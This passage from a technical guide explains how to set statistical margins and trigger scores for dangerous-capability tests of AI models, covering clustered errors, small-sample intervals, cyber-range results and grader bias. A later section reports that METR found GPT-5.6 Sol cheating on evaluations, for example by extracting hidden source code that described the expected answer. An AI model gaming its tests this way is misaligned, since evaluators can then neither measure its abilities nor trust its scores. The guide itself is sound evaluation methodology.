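The figures of 14% and 23% come from tests in which each attempt was a single answer with no tools. The researchers used a temperature of 0.3, which is lower than usual and makes models more consistent. Agents that work through many steps vary more. The largest possible narrowing equals 1 − √ICC, where ICC is the between-task share of the variance. It is 30% for GPT-5 on the FRAMES questions, where Mustahsan and colleagues measured an ICC of 0.496, and 45% for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, with an ICC of 0.304. It is 42% in Miller's invented case, where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and 20% in the hacking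 example, from 5 points to 4.

Still, a developer should run each task at least two or three times, because one run cannot show how much of the error comes from the choice of tasks and how much from randomness between runs. If a model solves 54 exercises out of 100 in a single run, it may solve those 54 every time and the rest never, or it may have a 54% chance on each. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* proves that, with one run per task, a 95% interval that is valid for every fixed set of tasks must sometimes be wide even when all runs would have agreed and the score was exactly right.

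Beyond that, the best number of runs depends on the cost of new tasks. Zhou and colleagues give a formula for it:

best number of runs = √(within-task variance / between-task variance × cost of a new task / cost of an attempt)

In the hacking example, the ratio of the variances is 0.09/0.16, or about 0.56. If building and checking a new exercise costs as much as 44 runs, the best number of runs per exercise is five. If new exercises cost nothing, the developer should run each exercise once and spend the whole budget on running more exercises. Dangerous-capability tests need specialists to write their tasks, which makes new tasks expensive, so several runs per task are usually worth the money.

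### Tasks that come in groups

The formula assumes the tasks are independent draws. Many tests break this assumption because their tasks come in groups, such as several questions about one passage or several exercises on one practice server. If the model can't get into a server, it may fail all the exercises there, so five exercises on one server carry less information than five on separate servers.

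Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such tests, a method from the social sciences. The developer subtracts the average score from each task's score, adds up these differences within each group, and squares each group's total. Then

clustered standard error = √(sum of the squared group totals) / number of tasks

If the tasks in a group are unrelated, the positive and negative differences tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If a model tends to succeed or fail on them together, the differences add up to large totals, which makes the result larger.

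Suppose the 100 hacking exercises run on 20 servers, five to a server, and the model solves 54 of them in one run. It solves all five exercises on six servers, three on four servers, two on six servers and none on four. The average is 2.7 solved exercises per server, so the differences from the average are 2.3, 0.3, −0.7 and −2.7. The squared differences for all 20 servers add up to 64.2, and the clustered standard error is √64.2 / 100, or 8.0 points, compared with 5.0 points if the exercises were independent. The one-sided 95% margin grows from 8 points to 13, which would lower the trigger score from 52% to 47%.

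Effects of this size occur in real tests. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error three times as large as the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages, it was 1.9 times as large. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger. Because the effect varies this much, a developer has to calculate it for its own test.

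Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how the random error in a score changes when a test of fixed length draws on fewer sources. GSM-Symbolic is a set of school mathematics problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. On 100 of these problems, a small mathematics model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The usual 95% interval was equally wide in both cases, and with 10 templates it contained the correct score only 51% of the time.

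Clustered methods need enough groups to work. One of them, the cluster bootstrap, repeatedly draws whole groups at random from the test and measures how much the score changes. With 10 templates, its 95% interval contained the correct score 85% of the time. Qiu also took 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects. The interval contained the correct score 53% of the time when the tasks came from two projects, and never when they came from one, because tasks from a single project contain no information about how projects differ.

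That information has to come from outside the test. The classical formula for the increase in variance, which survey statisticians call the design effect, is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of tasks per group and ρ is the correlation between the results of two tasks in the same group. (The ICC above is the correlation between two attempts at the same task.) The standard error grows by the square root of the design effect. Qiu estimated ρ from separate questions, got 0.74, and predicted a standard error of 9.4 points for the test with 10 templates, close to the measured 9.2. For SWE-bench Verified, published results of three other systems were enough to predict the spread for a typical new one. Software projects differ much less than templates, with a ρ of only 0.037.

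A high ρ also means that extra tasks from the same source add almost no precision. With a ρ of 0.74, going from five problems per template to ten reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%.

Qiu's method worked less well when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. The corrected 95% interval for 10 templates then contained the true value only 76% of the time. A developer whose danger level allows an attacker many tries should treat such an interval as too narrow. Some of Qiu's predictions also include a correction that lowers the predicted error when a test uses a large share of the available sources. This correction makes sense for a known pool such as SWE-bench's 12 projects, but it should not be used in a margin for hacking ability, because real networks form an open-ended set.

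### Why the usual interval fails on small tests

The intervals so far have been the score plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. These normal-theory intervals rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. Miller recommends them for tests with many questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that they are unsafe for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, and most tests of dangerous capabilities are smaller than that.

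They checked this with simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 100%, simulated 200 tests of each size for every rate, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. The 95% normal-theory interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. Intervals from the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the questions, also contained it less than 95% of the time.

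For a test with 100 independent tasks, a shortfall of 2.5 percentage points matters little compared with clustering, which can triple the standard error. The method fails much more badly when scores are near 0% or 100%. It estimates the standard error from the observed score, so a score of 0% gives a standard error of zero and an interval from 0% to 0%. A model with a true success rate of 5% would fail all 20 tasks of a short test 36% of the time, and the developer would then report zero ability with no uncertainty. Bowyer and colleagues show the same fault in real data from a 20-question test of tool use, where some intervals had zero width and others extended outside the possible range of scores.

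Three other intervals avoid this. The Wilson interval considers every possible true rate and uses the standard error that each would produce, instead of the standard error at the observed score. For an observed rate p, n tasks and z = 1.96, it is

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)

The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval excludes a true rate only if that rate would produce a score as high as the observed one or higher less than 2.5% of the time, or a score as low or lower less than 2.5% of the time. The Bayesian method starts with all true rates equally likely and updates on the results. After S successes in n tasks, the true rate has a Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S) distribution, and the interval covers the middle 95% of it. The table gives 95% intervals from all four methods.

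| Result | Normal theory | Wilson | Exact binomial | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 of 100 | 44–64% | 44–63% | 44–64% | 44–63% |
| 3 of 10 | 2–58% | 11–60% | 7–65% | 11–61% |
| 0 of 20 | 0–0% | 0–16% | 0–17% | 0–16% |

With 54 successes in 100 tasks, the choice of method for calculating the interval hardly matters. With 3 successes in 10, the normal-theory interval is too low at both ends. The low upper limit is the dangerous error for a trigger, because it can make a model look safely below the danger level when it isn't.

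Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or the Bayesian interval because the exact interval tends to be wider than necessary. There is a case for using the exact interval for a trigger, because it is the only one of the four that guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate, and the nuclear criterion also requires at least 95%. Its extra width causes some false triggers but does not make any trigger late.

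Another drawback of the Bayesian interval in this setting is that it depends on the starting assumption. A developer that assumed its model was probably weak would get a lower upper limit from the same data. A company that uses the method should set the starting assumption before the test, and the even one used here is the easiest to defend.

None of the three methods accounts for groups of tasks. In the simulations with grouped questions, only a Bayesian model that included the groups reached the right coverage at all test sizes. Bowyer and colleagues provide code for it.

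### When the model never succeeds

Many tests of dangerous capabilities end with no successes at all. A developer can still calculate how high the true rate might be. If the true rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance is exactly 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Successes | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 26% |
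| 0 of 20 | 14% |
| 0 of 59 | just under 5% |

If a model fails every try, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries, which gives 30% for 10 tries, 15% for 20 and 5% for 60. If a company's danger level is a success rate of 5%, it needs 59 tries with no successes before it can say with 95% confidence that the model is below that level. If the model succeeds once, the company needs 93 tries.

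An engineer can also meet the 95/95 criterion without assuming a bell curve, by measuring 59 independent errors and using the largest as the allowance for errors in one direction. This works because the chance that all 59 fall within the smallest 95% of possible errors is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

The limit's scope depends on how the developer chose the exercises. If the model attempts 59 different exercises drawn at random from all exercises of a given kind, the limit applies to its success rate on that whole kind. If it attempts one exercise 59 times, the limit applies only to that exercise, and the model might easily solve another.

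### Ten attempts at one simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack, from the first survey of the network to full control of it. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model later succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

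The exact 95% interval is about 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 and about 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. The two overlap so much that the newer version may be no better. Fisher's exact test, a standard check, calculates the probability that nine successes in 20 attempts would split at least as unevenly as six and three if the two versions were equally good. That probability is about 37% (p ≈ 0.37), so the difference is not statistically significant.

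A non-significant result on Fisher's test does not show that the two versions are equally capable. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the test is very cautious with small samples. A Bayesian calculation that starts with all success rates equally likely gives about a 90% chance that the newer version is better, but ten attempts each are too few to establish this.

A trigger based on this range would have the same problem. If a company set its danger level at a 60% chance of completing the attack, 3 successes in 10 attempts would not show that a model was below it, because the one-sided 95% upper limit is 61%. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference between true rates of 30% and 60%, testers need about 40 attempts with each model. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a typical run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on a later and harder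 range cost $168. At that price, 40 attempts would cost less than $7,000.

AISI also reports that the model completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, which helps distinguish a model that nearly finishes from one that fails at the start. But the steps form a chain, and one obstacle can keep the model from reaching any later step, so the ten attempts provide ten independent results, not 320.

### What one network says about others

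More attempts at The Last Ones would make the success rate on that range precise but provide almost no information about other networks. In the variance formula, the number of ranges, n, is one here, so the between-task term stays at full size however large the number of attempts, R, becomes. That term cannot be estimated from a single network because it measures differences between networks.

Results from the institute's other ranges suggest that the differences are large. The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested never completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck in the office part of the network before reaching the industrial equipment, so its failure is weak evidence of how well it could attack such equipment. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

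In December 2026 the institute published results for Zero Energy, a much harder range with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The one-sided 95% lower limit for that result is 78%, so its success rate on this range is almost certainly high.

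But all 12 runs took place on the same network. According to Help Net Security, a mistake in the router's configuration let the models disguise their connections as internal ones and reach protected machines directly. Nobody was defending the network, one of Windows' main security features was off, and there were no cloud services, which most real organisations use. Because these conditions were the same in every run, another hundred runs would bring the lower limit close to 100% without showing what the model would do on a network with a correctly configured router. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

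Short lists of separate tasks have a milder form of the problem. AISI uses a set of smaller hacking tasks to estimate time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given probability. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI acknowledges that a bigger sample could move its estimates up or down. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. If the six are a random draw from all hacking tasks of that length, and the model either always or never solves a given task, the one-sided lower limit on the share it can solve is 61%, so it might still fail on as many as 39% of such tasks. AISI's published intervals allow for this error by resampling tasks as well as runs. METR, a non-profit that measures time horizons for software work, also resamples tasks.

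A developer with a fixed number of attempts should spread them over as many networks as it can. Suppose a model's average success rate across networks is 60% and its rates on individual networks have a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error of the estimated average is about 30 points with sixty attempts at one network, but about 11 points with six attempts at each of ten networks.

Ten good ranges would be hard to get, since AISI spent five months building one, Zero Energy, according to Engadget. With very few ranges, the statistical method gives no usable answer. The 95/95 factor for three measurements is 7.655, so if the success rates on three ranges had a standard deviation of 20 points, the allowance for the next range would be 153 points on a 100-point scale. The nuclear standard's provision for missing data then applies, and the developer has to choose a bounding value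 and document why. One cautious choice is to act the first time a model completes any range that experts consider comparable to a real target. Such judgements can also be wrong, as AISI's was when it predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy.

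## How much a score depends on who or what grades it

The scorer in the hacking example rejected one correct solution because the model saved the file under an unexpected name, and the score dropped by 1 point. On a real test, switching scorers has changed scores by as much as 12 points.

### Three kinds of scorer

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares the strengths of programs, human experts and language models as scorers. A program that checks for a definite result, such as the contents of a hidden file, is fast and cheap and scores the same answer the same way every time. But it fails valid solutions that its author did not foresee. A Terminal-Bench task might require a script without specifying where to save it, while the test checks only one location. A program may also pass incomplete work if it checks only part of the task.

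Human experts can recognise an unexpected solution, and developers use them to check the other kinds of scorer. But experts are slow and expensive, and some grade more strictly than others. Anthropic considers a task good if two experts would independently reach the same verdict.

A language-model judge grades the attempt against a rubric (a list of what a successful answer must contain). It can grade thousands of written answers that no program could mark, but it may give the same answer different verdicts on different occasions, and it may consistently favour some kinds of answer.

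A program can usually check the result of a hacking exercise but not a written plan for a laboratory procedure, so tests of biological and chemical ability often need experts or judges to grade the answers.

### How well scorers agree

The simplest way to measure how much scorers disagree starts from *percent agreement*, the share of attempts on which two scorers give the same verdict. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured it in *MM-ToolSandBox* for a test in which agents use simulated apps to carry out requests, such as filling a shopping cart from product photos. A language model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, judges whether the agent succeeded. Three experts marked 100 attempts without seeing its verdicts, and the researchers treated the experts' majority verdict as correct.

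| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 32 | 12 | 44 |
| Experts fail | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| Total | 34 | 66 | 100 |

The judge and the experts agree on 32 + 54 attempts, or 86%. But they would agree on many attempts even if the judge passed 34% of them at random. Both would then pass an attempt 0.44 × 0.34, or 15%, of the time, and both would fail it 0.56 × 0.66, or 37%, of the time, so chance alone gives 52% agreement. *Cohen's kappa* measures how much of the remaining 48% the scorers achieve:

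kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.71

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Pairs of experts agreed 89% of the time, with a kappa of 0.78, so the judge came fairly close to the human level.

Percent agreement is least informative when nearly all attempts have the same result, which is common in tests of dangerous capabilities. Suppose a model succeeds at 5 of 100 exercises and a faulty script marks all 100 as failures. The script agrees with the experts 95% of the time even though it missed every success, and its kappa is 0.

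Real cases are less extreme. Ma and colleagues used a second judge to check whether the simulated user in each conversation behaved sensibly. The judge agreed with a human 77% of the time, but kappa was only 0.14 because the human had passed 90 of the 100 conversations. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports that three language models judging the ethics of research plans agreed more than 90% of the time, but with a kappa below 0.25 because nearly all the plans were sound. When one verdict is this rare, one or two judgments can change kappa a lot, so a developer should publish the full table of verdicts.

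*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to say how many people graded each answer, whether the grading was blind and how well the graders agreed. The agreement figure in its sample text, 0.81, is made up for illustration. Published agreement figures from real tests of biological, chemical or hacking ability are hard to find.

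Agreement among medical experts who grade written answers is a rough guide to how often biosecurity experts would agree. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), pairs of physicians agreed on 80% to 89% of answers, with kappas from 0.56 to 0.66. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), clinical experts agreed 69% to 78% of the time on three aspects of the answers. If biosecurity experts are similar, a second expert would disagree with between a tenth and a third of the first one's verdicts.

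### Why high agreement can hide a bias

Disagreements affect the score only if more of them go one way than the other. In the table above, the judge failed 12 attempts that the experts passed and passed 2 that the experts failed. Two in each direction cancel out, and the other 10 lower the score from 44% to 34%.

An open model, Qwen 3.5-397B, did slightly better on the same attempts, with 87% agreement and a kappa of 0.74, and it passed 51% of them. The two judges had almost the same kappa but were wrong in opposite directions, one 10 points too low and the other 7 points too high. Kappa does not show the direction of the error or its size in points, so a developer cannot use it to set a margin.

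On the full test of 258 tasks, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 48.8% with the usual judge, 53.5% with Gemini 3.0 Flash and 58.5% with Qwen. If the trigger score were 52%, two of these three scores would trigger action. Switching from the usual judge to Qwen raised the scores of ten agents by 3 to 12 points but hardly changed their ranking. Either judge would therefore be adequate for a leaderboard, but the choice between them can change whether an agent reaches a fixed trigger score.

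Ma and colleagues chose Claude 4.5 Sonnet as a judge partly because it rarely passes failed work, a tendency they call conservative. For a trigger, the cautious choice is a judge that rarely marks successful work as failed, because missed successes can delay the trigger.

Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that all the scorers share. The three experts worked from the same instructions as the judge, so a flaw in those instructions could mislead them all while agreement stayed high. For example, if a hacking rubric requires the model to exploit one particular vulnerability in a server, every scorer might fail a model that took control of the server another way, and they would agree perfectly. To catch this, the developer could give some attempts to a security specialist who hasn't seen the rubric and ask only whether the model took control of the server.

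Asking the same judge again doesn't help either. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had two small open models grade each answer three times and nine people grade the same answers. It found that a judge can be very consistent with itself and still agree poorly with people.

### Correcting for a scorer's mistakes

If a developer knows how often its scorer errs, it can correct the score. *Sensitivity* is the share of real successes that the scorer passes, and *specificity* is the share of real failures that it fails. The average score then follows from the true rate:

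observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

If the true success rate is 60% and the scorer has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the observed rate is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.05, or 56%. The scorer misses 6 points of real success and adds 2 points of false success. With the trigger score of 52% from the hacking example, a model exactly at the danger level would now fail to trigger action about one time in five instead of one in twenty.

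The same scorer raises low scores. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the bias changes direction at a true rate of

(1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity))

which is 33% here. A model with a true rate of 2% would score 6.7% on average, and nearly three quarters of its passes would be mistakes. When passes are rare, an expert can check every one by hand.

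Checking the attempts scored as passes does not find successes that the scorer missed, so the scorer's sensitivity, the share of real successes it scores as passes, matters even for a model that never passes. With a perfect scorer, 59 failures in a row put the 95% upper limit on the model's success rate just under 5%. With a sensitivity of 90%, it takes 66 failures.

To correct a score, the developer turns the first formula around:

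true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

An observed score of 56% gives 0.51 / 0.85, which is 60% again. The correction removes the bias but increases the random error, because dividing by 0.85 enlarges chance variation in the observed score. For 100 exercises, the standard error grows from 5.0 to 5.8 points.

Sensitivity and specificity are estimated from a calibration set of attempts that both the experts and the scorer have graded. Lee and colleagues add the uncertainty in these estimates as follows, where p is the observed rate, t the corrected rate, n the number of tasks, se the sensitivity, sp the specificity, and m₁ and m₀ the numbers of real successes and real failures in the calibration set.

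variance of t = [p(1 − p)/n + t² × se(1 − se)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀] / (se + sp − 1)²

With 50 successes and 50 failures in the calibration set, the standard error rises to 6.7 points, and the one-sided 95% margin grows from 8 points to 11. The developer could instead leave the scores uncorrected and subtract its margin from 56% rather than 60%, though it would still have to allow for the calibration error. If it corrected the scores and also started from 56%, it would count the bias twice.

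Small calibration sets leave a lot of uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give an example with a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 70% and an observed rate of 30%. Even with unlimited test tasks, it takes about 200 calibration examples to get a 95% interval less than 10 points wide.

For Claude 4.5 Opus, the correction based on error rates from the 100 expert-marked attempts raises the score from the usual judge from 48.8% to about 65% and lowers the score from Qwen from 58.5% to about 54%. The usual judge now gives the higher score, and the two scores still differ by about 11 points. The standard errors are about 8 and 6 points, so chance may explain the gap. The judges may also err at different rates on Opus than on the other agents in the calibration set.

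A scorer's accuracy can differ between the models it grades, which is a serious problem for a company that wants to calibrate its scorer once and reuse the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared how well judges graded two models on the same questions. The correction for a judge's errors divides by *Youden's J*, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. On biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Dividing by 0.09 makes errors about eleven times as large. When Fiedler applied one model's calibration to both, the weaker model came out confidently ahead in one comparison.

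New models are likely to cause this problem because they may solve tasks in ways the scorer doesn't recognise. Suppose the scorer's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% for a new model whose true rate is 60%. The model scores 50% on average, and the old calibration corrects that to only 53%. The developer therefore needs experts to grade some attempts by each new model.

Those expert grades also allow a different correction, called PPI++, which avoids dividing by J:

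estimate = experts' pass rate on the sample + weight × (judge's pass rate on all attempts − judge's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose experts pass 60% of a sample of the new model's attempts, and the judge passes 54% of the same sample and 56% of all attempts. If the judge's 2-point difference is given a weight of 1, the estimate is 62%. PPI++ uses the weight that minimizes random error, so a poor judge has less influence. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ stayed close to 95% coverage even when the judge was poor. It is therefore the safer choice for a trigger wherever the developer can afford the expert grading.

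### Separating the judge's noise from the model's

A single verdict from a judge can be unstable. The most consistent judge in *Rating Roulette* (2025) gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the cases in MT-Bench, a test of conversation. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges chose the better of two answers, and it took an average of 11 votes for the majority to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict of 50 votes.

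Average scores over many answers are much steadier than scores for single answers. *MÖVE* (2026), a test for German public administration, had one judge grade 200 answers per task ten times. The 95% intervals for the average scores were only about 1 to 2 points wide.

To compare noise from the judge with noise from the agent, Ma and colleagues first ran the judge three times on the same recorded attempts. The scores had a standard deviation of 0.95 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.79 for KIMI 2.6. They then repeated the whole test three times with fresh attempts, and the standard deviations were 1.21 and 0.70 points. A full run includes both kinds of noise, so the judge would account for about 60% of the run-to-run variance for GPT-5.4.

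KIMI's figures cannot both be right, since the judge alone can't vary more than the judge and the agent together. Three runs are too few to estimate either figure well, because the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the calculated one. The study does show that a standard error from full runs already includes the judge's noise, so a developer shouldn't add it again.

The choice of judge affects a score far more than one judge's inconsistency does. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges assess the safety of 141 responses to risky prompts. Differences between the judges' averages accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the overall result. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular responses, and 12.4% from judges responding differently to the wording of their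 instructions. Differences between repeated gradings by the same judge with the same wording contributed less than 0.5%.

Ordinary standard errors, which leave out the differences between judges, were 53% to 70% too small in Messing's safety test and a second study of political content. He projects that three judges with three wordings each would cut the standard error of the safety score by 49%, at nine times the cost of a single pass. Adding more wordings and eight repetitions would raise the cost to 120 times and reduce the error by only another 5%. His figures may not apply to capability tests, since 94% of the responses were judged safe and the disagreements concerned a few borderline cases. But *CyclicJudge* (2026) also found differences between judges, and for all five models on both benchmarks, scores varied more between judges than between repeated answers from the same model.

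Whether these differences count as random error depends on how the developer uses its judges. If one judge grades every attempt, its strictness is a bias, and neither more tasks nor more runs will reduce it. Averaging the grades of several judges from different companies reduces the bias to the extent that their mistakes differ, and the developer can estimate the remaining bias by comparing those grades with experts' grades. If there are no expert grades, the developer can use the highest score from any credible judge as its bounding value.

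### When the test itself is faulty

A grading program gives the same answer the same score every time, but the test itself may be wrong. SWE-bench Pro is a set of real programming tasks, 731 of them public. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the test.

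OpenAI first used an automatic filter to flag 286 tasks. AI agents then examined each one, running the tests and studying failed attempts, before a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the set. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. Nobody gave the other 445 tasks the same scrutiny, so the true share of broken tasks may be higher.

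The faults lower some scores and raise others. Some tests require details that the instructions never mentioned, so they fail correct work. Others check too little and pass incomplete work. The engineers judged this second fault to be the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents judged it to be so in 4.1%. The top score also suggests that models pass many broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of them.

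Suppose correct solutions to 30 of the 100 hacking exercises are always marked wrong. A model with a true rate of 60% would then score about 42%, below the trigger score of 52%. This 18-point bias is more than twice the margin for random error. Removing the 30 exercises would eliminate the bias and increase the standard error only from 4.9 to 5.9 points.

The reviewers should decide which exercises to remove without knowing whether the new model passed them. Otherwise they might remove the ones that make the model look dangerous. OpenAI's engineers formed a first opinion from the task, its tests and the reference solution before they looked at any model's attempts.

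Anthropic warns that when a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is usually flawed. A developer should therefore show that each task has a solution that passes before reporting an upper limit based on zero successes.

### When nobody has defined success

Vague instructions are a different problem from a faulty test. If a task doesn't say whether a program must support old file formats, experts can reasonably disagree about whether a solution without that feature is correct, and no single verdict is the right one. Anthropic describes a customer-service test in which Claude Opus 4.5 had to book a flight and found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. The test counted this as a failure.

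The choice of grading method can change a score greatly. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than it had with any other public model tested on the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated the model's time horizon (the length of task that it completes half the time) in three ways.

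| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, but it based this on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

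Part of the gap comes from missing information. When a model steals an answer, nobody learns whether it could have worked it out. Counting the attempt as a failure assumes it couldn't, which may bias the estimate downward. Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks. A developer can reduce this part of the gap by closing the loopholes and running those tasks again. Clearer instructions may also help, since METR believes wording affects how often models cheat.

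Whether a stolen answer should count as a success depends partly on which danger the company is worried about. If it worries that a model could do weeks of AI research without help, a stolen answer is no evidence of that, because real research problems don't come with hidden answers. If it worries about hacking, breaking into the test environment is evidence of that ability, and the attempt should probably count as a success on a hacking test.

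A wider margin can't solve this, because the highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. To cover that range, a company with a danger level of 40 hours would have to act at an estimate of less than 2 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is about level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, so a 2-hour trigger would apply to models that nobody considers close to the danger level.

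The company therefore has to decide, before it runs the test, how to count cheating. If it waits for the results, it can choose the method that keeps the model below the trigger score. It should also publish the scores from the other methods, so that outsiders can see whether the decision to act depended on that choice.

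## Combining the errors into a margin and a trigger score

Once a company has decided how to count every attempt, it can turn the random errors into a margin. It uses the same subtraction as the reactor engineers, but with the errors of an AI test instead of those of a pressure gauge. The example in this section is a hacking test with 50 exercises, compared with 100 in the earlier one. The model attempts each exercise five times, and differences between exercises account for 60% of the variance in its results.

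### The calculation step by step

1. State the danger level in the units of the score. Here it is a true success rate of 60%, with one try per exercise.
2. Work out the standard error for a model exactly at the danger level. A single attempt by such a model has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24, of which 0.144 lies between exercises and 0.096 within them. The variance formula for tasks and runs gives 0.144/50 + 0.096/250, or 0.00326. The square root is 5.7 points.
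3. Combine this with the other independent random errors by root-sum-square, which means squaring each one, adding the squares and taking the square root. If graders and infrastructure each contribute a standard deviation of 1 point, the total is √(5.7² + 1² + 1²), or 5.9 points.
4. Multiply by 1.645 to get the margin for random error, 9.7 points.
5. Add any known bias that lowers scores, at full size. For now there is none.
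6. Subtract the result from the danger level. The trigger score is 60 − 9.7, or 50.3%.

The company then acts on any model that scores 50.3% or more. A model with a true level of exactly 60% would score below that about 5% of the time, and the company would act too late. The chance is smaller for more capable models. At a true level of 65% it is about 0.5%, compared with 19% if the company had waited for a score of 60%.

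The standard error in step 2 is calculated at the danger level, not at the score a model gets, because the company has to fix its trigger score before the test and needs to know how low a dangerous model might score. The choice hardly matters in the middle of the scale, where the standard error is 5.9 points at 60% and 6.0 at 50%, but it matters a lot near the ends. With a danger level of 20%, the same test has a standard error of 4.9 points and a trigger score of 12%. A company that used the observed score instead would calculate almost no error for a model that failed nearly everything.

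No model may yet exist at the danger level, so the company has to take the 60% share from models that score near it. For GPT-5 on GAIA and FRAMES, Mustahsan and colleagues measured shares between 50% and 77%. If the company has no such data, it can assume that all the variance lies between exercises. Repeated runs would then not reduce the margin, which would be 11.6 points. This is a bounding value, as the term is used in nuclear safety, and it is only 2 points wider than the margin with the 60% share.

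Ordinary noise from graders and servers is already part of the variation between runs, so the two 1-point terms in step 3 cover only errors that shift the whole score at once. For example, if the company draws its graders from a pool, this month's graders may be a little stricter than usual. The company can measure this error by having several graders mark the same recorded attempts and taking the standard deviation of their average scores.

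For the infrastructure, it can look for extra variation between days. In one version of the earlier five-day example, the daily scores had a standard deviation of about 6 points when the calculation predicted 3. The shared part was √(6² − 3²), or 5.2 points a day. For the average of five days, this comes to 2.3 points.

Root-sum-square relies on the errors partly cancelling. In their 2014 draft, NRC staff accepted it only for errors that are statistically independent and that follow a bell curve or fit inside one. Suppose that busy servers cut some answers short and that strict graders are especially hard on cut-off answers. These two errors then tend to rise together, so the cautious course is to add them (1 + 1 = 2 points) and then combine the sum with the 5.7 by root-sum-square. The margin becomes 10.0 points. Adding all three errors would give a margin of 12.7 points.

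The company also has to express all the terms at the same number of standard deviations before combining them, as the 2018 ISA standard requires for instruments. If one team reports grader error as a 95% interval of plus or minus 2 points, the company has to halve the 2 points before combining them with a standard deviation for the infrastructure.

### How the margin changes with the test

The table shows the same calculation for other designs.

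| Test | Standard error | Margin | Trigger score |
|---|---|---|---|
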